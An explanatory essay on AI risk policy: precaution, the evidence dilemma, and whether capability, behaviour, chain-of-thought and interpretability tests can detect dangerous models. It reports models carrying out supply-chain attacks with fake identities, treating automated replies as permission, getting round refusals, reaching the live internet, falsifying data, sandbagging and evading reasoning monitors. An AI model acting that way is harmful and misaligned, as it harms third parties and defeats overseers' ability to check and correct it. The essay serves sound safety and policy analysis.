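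The strict precautionary question, whether to act before any harm appears, now arises only for the worst outcomes. A regulator can count the victims of voice-cloning fraud and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But these cases provide little evidence about whether AI could escape human control, because the swindler remains in control of the voice-cloning program.

Small harms do show how people respond to them. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users but had no way to carry out the threats. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on its cause. Because Microsoft kept the evidence to itself, other developers mostly couldn't learn from this harmless failure.

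### Asking the experts

None of this evidence gives a rate, so people who want a figure for p ask experts, whose answers vary widely. The medians in the survey that Jones cites were 5 and 10 percent, but the physicist Max Tegmark puts the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90 percent, according to PC Gamer. Others consider loss of control implausible. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

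Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence. He calls it the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who had worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Demanding this calculation is a reasonable way to make companies show their reasoning. But the physicists of the 1940s could calculate from well-understood forces, while a company today would have to estimate most of the inputs by judgement. The result would still be an expert opinion, though writing down its assumptions would improve it.

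Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can check such estimates against past data, but governments still have to choose. Anyone who rejects a precaution because they think the danger is too unlikely is also estimating, without past data, that p is below the break-even point.

A rough estimate of the risk is sometimes enough to make a decision. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger should refuse, and the same would be true at 10 percent or one in 10,000. The exact figure matters more when a precaution requires a large sacrifice. If a long pause were justified only by a risk above 15 percent, the survey medians would count against it and Tegmark's estimate would count in favour.

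### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions with the evidence in this state, a problem the international reviews call the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in measures that prove useless, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied this dilemma to loss of control. If progress is very fast and models commonly behave well only for show, there may be too little time left for the necessary research once the danger is clear.

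Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that early measures rest on little evidence and are therefore more likely to backfire, but it also argues that waiting to observe severe harm before fixing it is unworkable. The company would prepare now for some risks and put off preparing for others until there is evidence about the abilities that would make them possible. This saves effort on dangers that never arrive, but it works only if the evidence appears before the danger. The company expects that it will, as long as safety research speeds up alongside everything else.

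Some people want a higher standard of proof. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand the *marginal* risk, meaning what AI adds to the dangers of older computer systems. Casper and colleagues warn that if governments can't regulate until the evidence is strong, it may never become strong, because companies hold most of it and have little reason to share it.

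Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent years calling for more research, which served to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". This history shows that people can misuse such a demand, but it doesn't show that any particular opponent of AI regulation is doing so. Someone who asks for more evidence may be right that there isn't enough.

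Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on an ingredient in food. *Process* rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues concede that a lack of understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing understanding. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models with the government, reporting incidents and protecting employees who report violations.

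Process rules remove much of the dilemma, and they fit Alan Randall's view of measures that produce evidence. They also narrow the gap between the two camps. The 17 academics whom Casper and colleagues criticise most sharply had asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy", and a duty to report incidents commits a government to very little. But process rules can't stop anything. If a report reveals a danger that is already spreading, a government that has postponed its substantive rules will have no power to act on it.

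### Fire alarms and warning shots

Even good evidence may not lead people to act. In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

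Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm's main use is social. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But everybody hears the alarm and knows that the others have heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. He claimed that nothing will do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly anything a person can. In his view, there will be signs, but people will keep disagreeing about them until it is too late to prepare.

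The July incident partly tests this claim, although Yudkowsky was writing about the arrival of AGI rather than about accidents. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and halted some of its training for a time, which is a stronger reaction than that of the students who ignored smoke. But if an alarm is something that settles whether to act, the incident wasn't one, because people still disagree about what it showed. Gyges argues that the quiet months since then are reassuring, and the Salon commentary blames the tester's safeguards.

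People who expect a clearer warning, perhaps a disaster that kills some people but not most, can point out that weaker systems come before stronger ones and tend to fail clumsily. The agents in July, for example, left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. Others argue that later systems may leave fewer traces, partly because of how developers respond to earlier failures. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising a model for evading oversight may teach it to produce output that monitors don't catch. A company that fixes each visible fault could therefore end up with a system whose faults are harder to see.

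It is also uncertain whether people would heed a warning disaster. Britain's response to thalidomide suggests they might, but that case involved a single product and thousands of injured children whose parents could demand new rules. A near miss leaves no such group to press for change. Inside OpenAI, the signs of late May didn't reach the people who needed them, even though this was within one company whose staff had good reason to want to know.

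One approach is to decide in advance what will count as an alarm. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and an engineer who stops an expensive experiment over a false alert has still followed the rule. The rule covers only OpenAI's computers, and no government has set up an equivalent for the whole industry.

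## Can today's tests detect a dangerous AI system?

Precautions that take effect at an agreed warning sign require a detection tool, meaning any method intended to show that an AI system is dangerous before it does harm. Testers measure what a model can do, watch how it behaves, read its written reasoning and inspect its internal workings, and developers sometimes let outsiders do the same. These tools have caught real problems, but testers learn much more from a bad result than from a good one, because a single harmful run proves that the model can act that way, while a harmless run may only mean that they set the wrong task.

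Much of the recent evidence concerns two models that OpenAI released in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in July and the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September.

### What a model can do

A capability test gives a model tasks and scores the results. Some tests resemble written exams, but the most demanding hacking tests use a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it.

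AISI published the results in December 2026. Each model had to take control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research department, starting with no login details. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

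The result may overstate the danger to real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, which include a wrongly configured router that gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were there to respond to the attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

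But the result may also understate what the models can do. AISI says that better supporting software, more computing power or a person steering the model could all improve performance. When capability tests miss danger, it is usually because a score shows only the least that a model can do. Testers normally cap how much computing power a model may use on a task, and AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability. A model that fails may simply have reached the cap. Scores can also overstate ability. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, and a model that cheats may get a high score without the skill that the test was meant to measure.

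Some tests have become too easy. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The most capable models are now near the limit of what its tasks can measure, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It got three incompatible figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests can still show that a model is more capable than an older one, but not by how much, and a capability threshold set above the range they can measure is useless.

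Other tests are too slow. A trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory biology appeared in 2026, but it used models from mid-2025, so its findings can't settle how much the models of late 2026 would help. Capabilities can change a lot in less time than that. In Zero Energy, Sol could not break into the network, but Astra, which came out about two months later, could. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that when models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

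### How a model behaves

A model capable of great harm may never be inclined to cause it. Behaviour tests measure inclination by giving a model an opportunity to do something it shouldn't and recording whether it does.

AISI had a notable success with such a test in September 2026. It gave models difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing real was at risk. Nobody had asked the models to attack anything outside the challenge, but in 29.2 percent of runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete *supply-chain attack*, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

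Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra's methods included inventing identities to deceive software developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity in its products, so the 29.2 percent reflects the model's own tendencies rather than what customers would see.

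The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, reports results from an earlier round of AISI's test. Astra went beyond its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This suggests that explicit instructions are an easy precaution, although people often leave such limits unstated.

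The same model did much better on OpenAI's own behaviour tests. The table shows each model's failure rate on four of those tests.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety reviewer has just refused a command | Retrying the command or getting round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error blocks the task | Looking for another way past the barrier | 64% | 19% |
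| A hacking task is extremely hard or impossible | Attacking an off-limits system that holds an answer | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board urges agents to act improperly | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |

Astra respected limits far better than Sol in this table, but AISI found that Astra carried out attacks more than four times as often. The results are consistent because each test measures behaviour in one kind of situation. OpenAI designed the hacking test after the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Astra left the off-limits system alone in that test. AISI drew on other incidents to look for attacks on public software projects, and it found many. OpenAI accepts that a result of zero in its test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

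The AISI test also depended on knowing what to look for, since testers modelled it on attacks that AI systems had already made on real software projects. Testers can turn each accident into a test for the next model, which is a good reason to report accidents. But they can't do this for a danger that has never appeared before. AISI says spotting such novel failures "remains an urgent and open technical question".

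### Does the model know it is a test?

A behaviour test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it is becoming more common. In one OpenAI training run, it rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra opportunities to deceive or sabotage. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. These figures include only cases where the model wrote down its suspicion.

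Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but it did not consider this substantial evidence about Astra's inclinations, good or bad, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness and there was so little time to test. This problem has continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor.

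Evaluation awareness can make a model behave better than usual, so testers miss a danger. It can also cause a false alarm if the model behaves worse because it believes nothing real is at stake. AISI's result may be partly a false alarm of this kind, since Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much that influenced the attacks. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their task. If a model can mistake the real world for a simulation, its attacks on simulated targets are still worrying.

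Testers can respond by making tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had earlier given to a coding agent and had the models Sol and Astra each redo the final step, while another AI model imitated the computer's responses. To check how realistic the simulations were, it had a judge model pick the original from pairs of real and simulated runs. The judge wrongly picked the simulated run 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, and Sol received 73.

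In this more realistic test, Astra's output still showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's output showed it, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reasonable evidence that Astra's better record on these tasks is not only due to behaving well when it detects a test, at least when that awareness shows in its writing. The evidence doesn't cover situations that OpenAI's staff had never given a coding agent, where a novel danger would be most likely to appear.

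### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this text for signs of bad intentions. The chain of thought showed investigators of the July break-in that some agents knew their target was out of bounds. In AISI's simulations, it showed that Astra had sometimes recognised a reply as automated and gone ahead anyway.

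Reading a model's reasoning is especially useful when its actions look innocent. If a model does badly on a dangerous-capability test, its answers alone may not show whether it lacked the skill or held back on purpose (*sandbagging*). The reasoning is one of the few places where sandbagging might show.

Checking a model's written reasoning for signs of danger works only if that reasoning reflects how the model reaches its decisions. OpenAI tested this by instructing models to change how they wrote their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for texts of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 percent. A model's ability to change its written reasoning on request makes that reasoning weaker evidence of what it intends, though it doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything.

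OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information, and it could underperform in a test without being noticed when OpenAI told it to. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to evade its monitors, so it doesn't show how often Astra would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, which would be a more serious failure. Still, the company expects that a similar decline in future models would soon leave it with "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

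OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it is more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because in the comparison on 54,218 tasks OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. A model that writes down less incriminating information could be flagged less often without behaving any better. This is less of a problem for the test with the off-limits system, because an attack on a computer system is visible in the model's actions.

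### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internals would let testers avoid relying on what it writes. As a model runs, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers look for patterns in them that accompany a particular idea or behaviour. For instance, they might record the activations while a model gives true and false answers, train a small program called a probe to tell the two apart, and then run the probe while the model does other work. If it worked well enough, the probe could flag a lie that was not apparent from the model's answer or its written reasoning.

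However, a probe learns from examples researchers have collected, and nobody has examples of a model deceiving people to cause a catastrophe. The pattern that accompanies a false answer about geography may be absent when a model misreports its own work. In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues judge that research on models' internals is useful but has fundamental limitations, as capability tests do, and can't yet give strong assurances about advanced AI. OpenAI says it is still investigating alternatives to reading a model's reasoning, including monitoring its activations.

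### Letting outsiders test

An outside audit can use any of these methods, but it adds a tester who has different ideas about what might go wrong and less to gain from a launch. The contrast between AISI's result and OpenAI's own zeros is a good argument for outside audits.

Outsiders have also found faults in AI products. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team found two previously unknown security flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using.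 If the team had stopped sooner, it might have reported the flaws as harmless.

Time and access are the main limits on what outsiders can find. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of those days. Apollo had never had access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. Developers grant this access voluntarily, and an auditor who gets too little can't easily tell what a longer test would have shown.

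Audits can also cause harm. In one of its hacking tests, AISI found that AI agents had reached the live internet. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Sol took the other two.

### How much is a clean result worth?

Suppose a model takes a test 1,000 times and never misbehaves. If its true rate of misbehaviour were 0.3 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997^1000, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a model given a million such tasks a day would misbehave about 3,000 times. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

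In one scenario from Apollo's work on Astra, the model was helping with research on AI welfare and had an opportunity to falsify data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that false data would do. By the same calculation, the rate under those instructions is below about 0.015 percent.

That limit holds only if the runs are independent and the model behaves the same way in use as in testing. Twenty thousand runs of one scenario reveal very little about other ways the model could cause harm. And if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, more runs of the same test won't show how it behaves in use.

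How much a pass should reassure somebody about a model depends on the share of dangerous models the test catches. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, so a model picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If a test catches 60 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones, 40 dangerous models and 855 safe ones pass. A model that passes then has a 40 / 895, or 4.5 percent, chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only 20 percent of the dangerous models, 80 of them pass along with the 855 safe ones, and the chance is 8.6 percent.

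Failing a test is much more informative than passing one. With the better test, 60 dangerous models and 45 safe ones fail, so a model that fails has a 57 percent chance of being dangerous. Even with the worse test, the chance is 31 percent.

These invented figures can be compared with the earlier invented case, in which restraint was worthwhile whenever the probability of catastrophe was above 0.2 percent. If a dangerous model is one that would cause that catastrophe, a pass on either test leaves the probability far above that level. A test would have to catch more than 98 percent of dangerous models for a pass to bring the probability below 0.2 percent. No developer can show that a test is that good, because measuring the percentage it catches would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous.

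Running several tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. If a second test also catches 60 percent of dangerous models and misses them independently of the first, a model that passes both has a 1.9 percent chance of being dangerous. If both tests miss the same models, perhaps because those models recognise when they are being tested, the second pass adds no information and the chance stays between 4 and 5 percent. This evaluation awareness could affect every behaviour test a developer runs, so passing many of them may be little better evidence of safety than passing one.

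### Could testing ever establish safety?

Häggström argues in his 2025 paper that testing before release can't establish that an advanced model is safe. One of his reasons is that the public will use a model in far more situations than any tester can try. He points out that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release, although OpenAI had tested it.

AI systems, like other products, can't be tested in every situation they might meet. Engineers don't test a bridge under every possible load either, but they understand how loads affect steel, so they can work out from a few tests how the bridge will behave under other loads. Janků and colleagues find no established science of that kind for AI. Without one, testers have much weaker grounds for predicting how a model will behave in situations unlike those they tested.

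Häggström also calls testing circular. The results are trustworthy only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive the testers, but one purpose of the tests is to find out whether it would deceive people. In August 2025, he thought frontier models were close to being able to deceive testers. Astra managed to underperform unnoticed when told to, which suggests that he was right about the ability but doesn't show whether the model would do so unprompted.

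Tests can rule out some dangers by showing that a model lacks the abilities they require. If the model can't do the harmful thing even when conditions favour it, a developer doesn't have to predict what the model will want or try every situation. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing this way that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's record on Zero Energy is the kind of evidence the template needs. Sol failed every time against a network with no security staff, which is a good reason to think that it would also fail against an equally hardened network with security staff, if it were working alone and with a similar budget.

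The reply is sound, but it applies to fewer systems as models improve. It also assumes that testers have drawn out the model's full ability, which is safe to assume when a model is too weak to recognise a test but doubtful when it can hide what it can do. Janků and colleagues describe a sequence of arguments a developer might use to defend a system. The developer first argues that the system cannot cause a catastrophe. Once that is no longer true, the developer has to argue that the controls on it are strong enough, and later that the system can be trusted despite its abilities.

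Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability had reached "Critical", the highest level of danger on its scale. The company later confirmed that it had. The case for releasing Astra therefore depends on the company's safeguards and the model's inclinations, rather than on a lack of hacking ability. Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines tests of inclination most.

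Häggström also objects that testing comes too late to be fully safe, because a model has to run before anyone can test it. A model that was very good at manipulating people might manipulate the testers. The July break-in and AISI's own incident both happened during tests. Testers can reduce this risk by isolating their computers and by checking early, less capable versions of a model during training. Early checks work only if a dangerous ability grows gradually enough to show up in one version before it can do damage in the next. But on Zero Energy, the success rate went from zero to 100 percent between one flagship model and its successor.

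## What can precaution do when no detection tool exists?

On 18 March 1937, a gas explosion destroyed a school in New London, Texas, shortly before classes ended for the day. School officials had saved money by heating the building with residue gas from a local gasoline company. A faulty pipe connection let the gas leak into a closed space under the building, where it built up unnoticed because it had no smell. According to *For Today's Responders, 1937 Texas Tragedy Still Carries Lessons for Avoiding Disaster* (2015), from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, the gas ignited when a maintenance worker switched on an electric sander.

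Official counts of the dead differ slightly. A federal report, *Explosion In School Building At New London, Tex., March 18, 1937* (Parker, 1937), counted 280 pupils and 14 teachers. *Gas Utilities and Pipeline Safety*, a history of gas regulation in Texas, gives 293 deaths, including visitors. Within four days of the explosion, a state representative was urging emergency action on a bill to make gas companies add a strong-smelling chemical to their gas, according to *The Evolution of the Texas Railroad Commission and its Historic Dedication* (2018) by TXOGA, the state's oil and gas trade association. The legislature passed the bill, and the state regulator adopted its odorant rule on 27 July.

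Gas companies began adding ethyl mercaptan, which smells foul, to another kind of fuel gas in the 1880s (Dunn, 2016, *Fuel Gas Odorization*). *Use of Ethyl Mercaptan to Detect Leaks in Natural-Gas Distribution Systems* (Sayers, Fieldner and colleagues, 1930) describes a trial on the pipes of two Ohio towns, partly to learn whether the smell would rise through the ground from buried leaks. So a detector existed seven years before the explosion, but Texas didn't require anyone to use it. AI regulators are in a worse position because nobody has yet found a comparable detector for AI.

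### What a smell provides

A smell gives people a reason to suspect a particular building. The pupils in New London had complained of headaches for some time, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety, and the adults paid little attention. Headaches have many causes, so they were weak grounds for closing a school. A school board that worried about leaks in general could have turned off the gas in all its buildings or in none. Similarly, regulators who can't tell which AI models are dangerous can restrict all of them or none, unless they have some other basis for singling out a few.

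A detector also makes a rule enforceable. Without one, a developer accused of breaking a law against training dangerous models could reply that nobody had shown its model to be dangerous, and the regulator could not prove otherwise. With a detector, people can tell when to stop being careful. After a gas leak is repaired, for example, a family can go back inside once the smell has gone. If they had no way to detect gas, they couldn't tell whether the repair had worked.

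A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. The American rule that Dunn quotes requires that people with a normal sense of smell be able to notice gas at a fifth of the lowest concentration that can explode. For methane, that fifth is about 1 percent. In the kitchen where a leak adds one percentage point every ten minutes, the family would have 40 minutes to leave after the smell becomes noticeable. Today's AI tests do catch some dangerous behaviour, but a pass is weak evidence of safety, and nobody can say how much warning a failure gives.

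### Easy to change, hard to foresee

The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, people have built their lives and businesses around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a government in 1908 could easily have altered how people designed and used cars, but it couldn't have predicted the air pollution they would cause.

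*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions that vary from case to case, and shows that people can sometimes control a new technology well. Engineers can't calculate every way a nuclear reactor or an airliner might fail, but strong control makes up for this. A fairly small number of competent organisations run these systems, almost everybody agrees that they need strict safety rules, and engineers can add several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster. The hardest cases have been those in which scientists discovered a new way for something to do harm after it was in wide use, as with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

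AI fits both descriptions, at different stages. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre and a lot of money, so a government can find the few companies that do it. Governments have much less control once people have downloaded a model's weights or a hospital has reorganised its work around a model. The same article lists AI among technologies whose names cover so many different things that rules easily target the wrong ones.

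To cope with ignorance, Collingridge also advised choosing technologies that people can correct later, keeping alternatives available, and making systems tolerant of error. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite his dilemma often neglect this advice. For AI, it would favour offering a model through a service the company can switch off, rather than publishing its weights, and ensuring that hospitals can still work without the model. These steps need no detection tool, but they assume that people notice a mistake in time to correct it, so they offer little protection against sudden, permanent harm.

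### What does a delay buy?

Suppose governments halt frontier AI development for two years, and developers still have the same methods, tests and plans at the end. If going ahead before the halt would have carried a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, going ahead afterward carries the same chance, so the halt has delayed the risk without reducing it.

One reply is that moving a risk is worth something. Everybody gets two more years of life before facing the danger, and people value two extra years even though they will die eventually. A simple calculation shows how far this reply goes. Count an ordinary year of life as 1 and a year with the new AI as 1 + b, where b is the improvement it brings. If p is the chance that launching kills everyone at once, a year's delay replaces a year worth (1 − p) × (1 + b) on average with an ordinary year worth 1. The delay is therefore worthwhile if

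(1 − p) × (1 + b) < 1

If p is 10 percent, that holds as long as AI would make life less than about 11 percent better. Someone who expects benefits that small should accept the delay even if nobody learns anything during it.

But if nothing changes, the same calculation will give the same answer a year later and every year after that. Anyone who accepts a delay on these grounds alone should want AI never to be launched. When the risk never falls, Bostrom's figures likewise favor launching either immediately or never. The calculation also leaves out any years of life that AI might add, which would count against waiting. Postponement alone can therefore support a permanent ban, but the case for a two-year halt in particular also requires a reason to expect something to change in those two years.

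The change could be a better test, a stronger safeguard, or an agreement between rivals. The invented case from earlier gives a rough idea of how likely the change must be to justify a halt. Suppose a year's halt costs 1 percent of a year's world output, a catastrophe would cost 50 years of output, and a working detector would remove half the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, the halt is worth its cost when it raises the chance of having a detector before launch by more than 0.8 percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 percent, the halt must raise it by more than 10 points. A halt could also add nothing, or do harm, if it cut safety researchers off from the newest models or if companies reduced their research budgets while they had nothing to sell.

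### Stopping until there is a detector

Governments can act in several ways without a detection tool. These differ in what officials must be able to check and in what could end the restraint.

| Response | What officials must check | What could end the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| General stop | Whether anyone is training frontier models | A detector that works |
| Proxy trigger | The stand-in for danger, such as computing power | A change in the trigger, or in the duties attached to it |
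| Containment by assumed hazard | Whether the barriers hold | Evidence gathered behind the barriers |
| Safety case | The developer's argument and evidence | A case that the regulator accepts |
| Detection research | Whether the new tools work | No restraint to end |

A general stop gives the most protection while it lasts, provided everyone obeys it. But it stops harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and nobody knows how long it will last. If the chance of inventing a detector is 10 percent a year, the average wait is 10 years, with a 35 percent chance of a longer one. If the chance is 2 percent a year, the average wait is 50 years.

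Some precautions do end because researchers find out what they needed to know. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, gives the example of the airline ban on using electronic devices during take-off and landing. Airlines feared the signals might disturb the aircraft's systems, though there was little or no evidence that they did. Aircraft makers studied reports of interference and put planes without passengers through take-off and landing procedures on the ground, and this research helped to end the ban. It worked because researchers could study the danger without exposing passengers to it, and because everyone could recognise a good result by checking that the instruments worked properly.

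The condition "until a detector exists" is vague, because people could argue indefinitely about whether a tool is good enough. A government could make it more definite by having one team hide harmful tendencies in test models and a second team look for them. Even if a tool found all 100 of 100 hidden tendencies, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 3 percent of such tendencies. The result would be weaker evidence about tendencies that arise naturally in training, which may look different from planted ones. A workable condition would name the test, the required score and the judge, and specify what happens if nobody has passed by a certain date.

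### Measuring something else

A proxy trigger uses something officials can measure, so they don't need to detect the danger itself. Mercaptan, the odorant in natural gas, is a proxy of this kind. Nobody can smell methane, so people smell the mercaptan and infer that methane is there. The inference is reliable because gas companies add the odorant before the gas reaches customers, and rules set how strong the smell must be at a given concentration of gas.

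For AI, the usual proxy is the amount of computation used in training. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when plans are still easy to change, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned length of the run. Officials can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable, and some dangers require high capability.

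Computation is only an indirect sign of a model's danger, and it becomes less reliable over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every nine months, a model that just reached a regulatory threshold today could be matched in three years with a sixteenth of the computation. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch the newer model, and each reduction would subject more developers of ordinary products to the rules.

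A trigger based on training can't respond to what happens after training. No one would have predicted from the size of a training run that the agents in the July break-in would work together.

A trigger based on technique works no better. Botes (2023) points out in *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty* that the European Union's first draft AI rules, from April 2021, listed so many techniques that a pocket calculator might have counted as AI.

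These faults matter less if crossing the trigger only brings extra scrutiny. The developer of a harmless model that crosses it then has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas under a ban they would have to give up the model. Most compute thresholds in existing laws only bring extra scrutiny. Under either approach, dangerous models below the trigger still get no scrutiny.

### Treating the unknown as dangerous

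In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and put them into bacteria, which copied the new DNA as they multiplied. Nobody knew how this *recombinant DNA* would behave. A bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might be harmless, or it might infect laboratory staff and spread. Biologists had no test to identify dangerous experiments before doing them.

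In a letter published in July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. Guttinger describes the first as giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the second as joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes the letter's milder advice on a third kind, that plans to join animal DNA to bacterial DNA should "not be undertaken lightly". The moratorium was voluntary, and the group called for an international meeting to decide what to do next.

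That meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. One participant, Philippe Kourilsky, later described the problem they faced: how could anyone find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing experiments, and so taking some risk?

They assumed a level of danger for each type of experiment and required matching containment. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they adopted the principles that containment should be an essential part of every experiment's design and that its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment included sealed cabinets and controlled airflow. In case those barriers failed, biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

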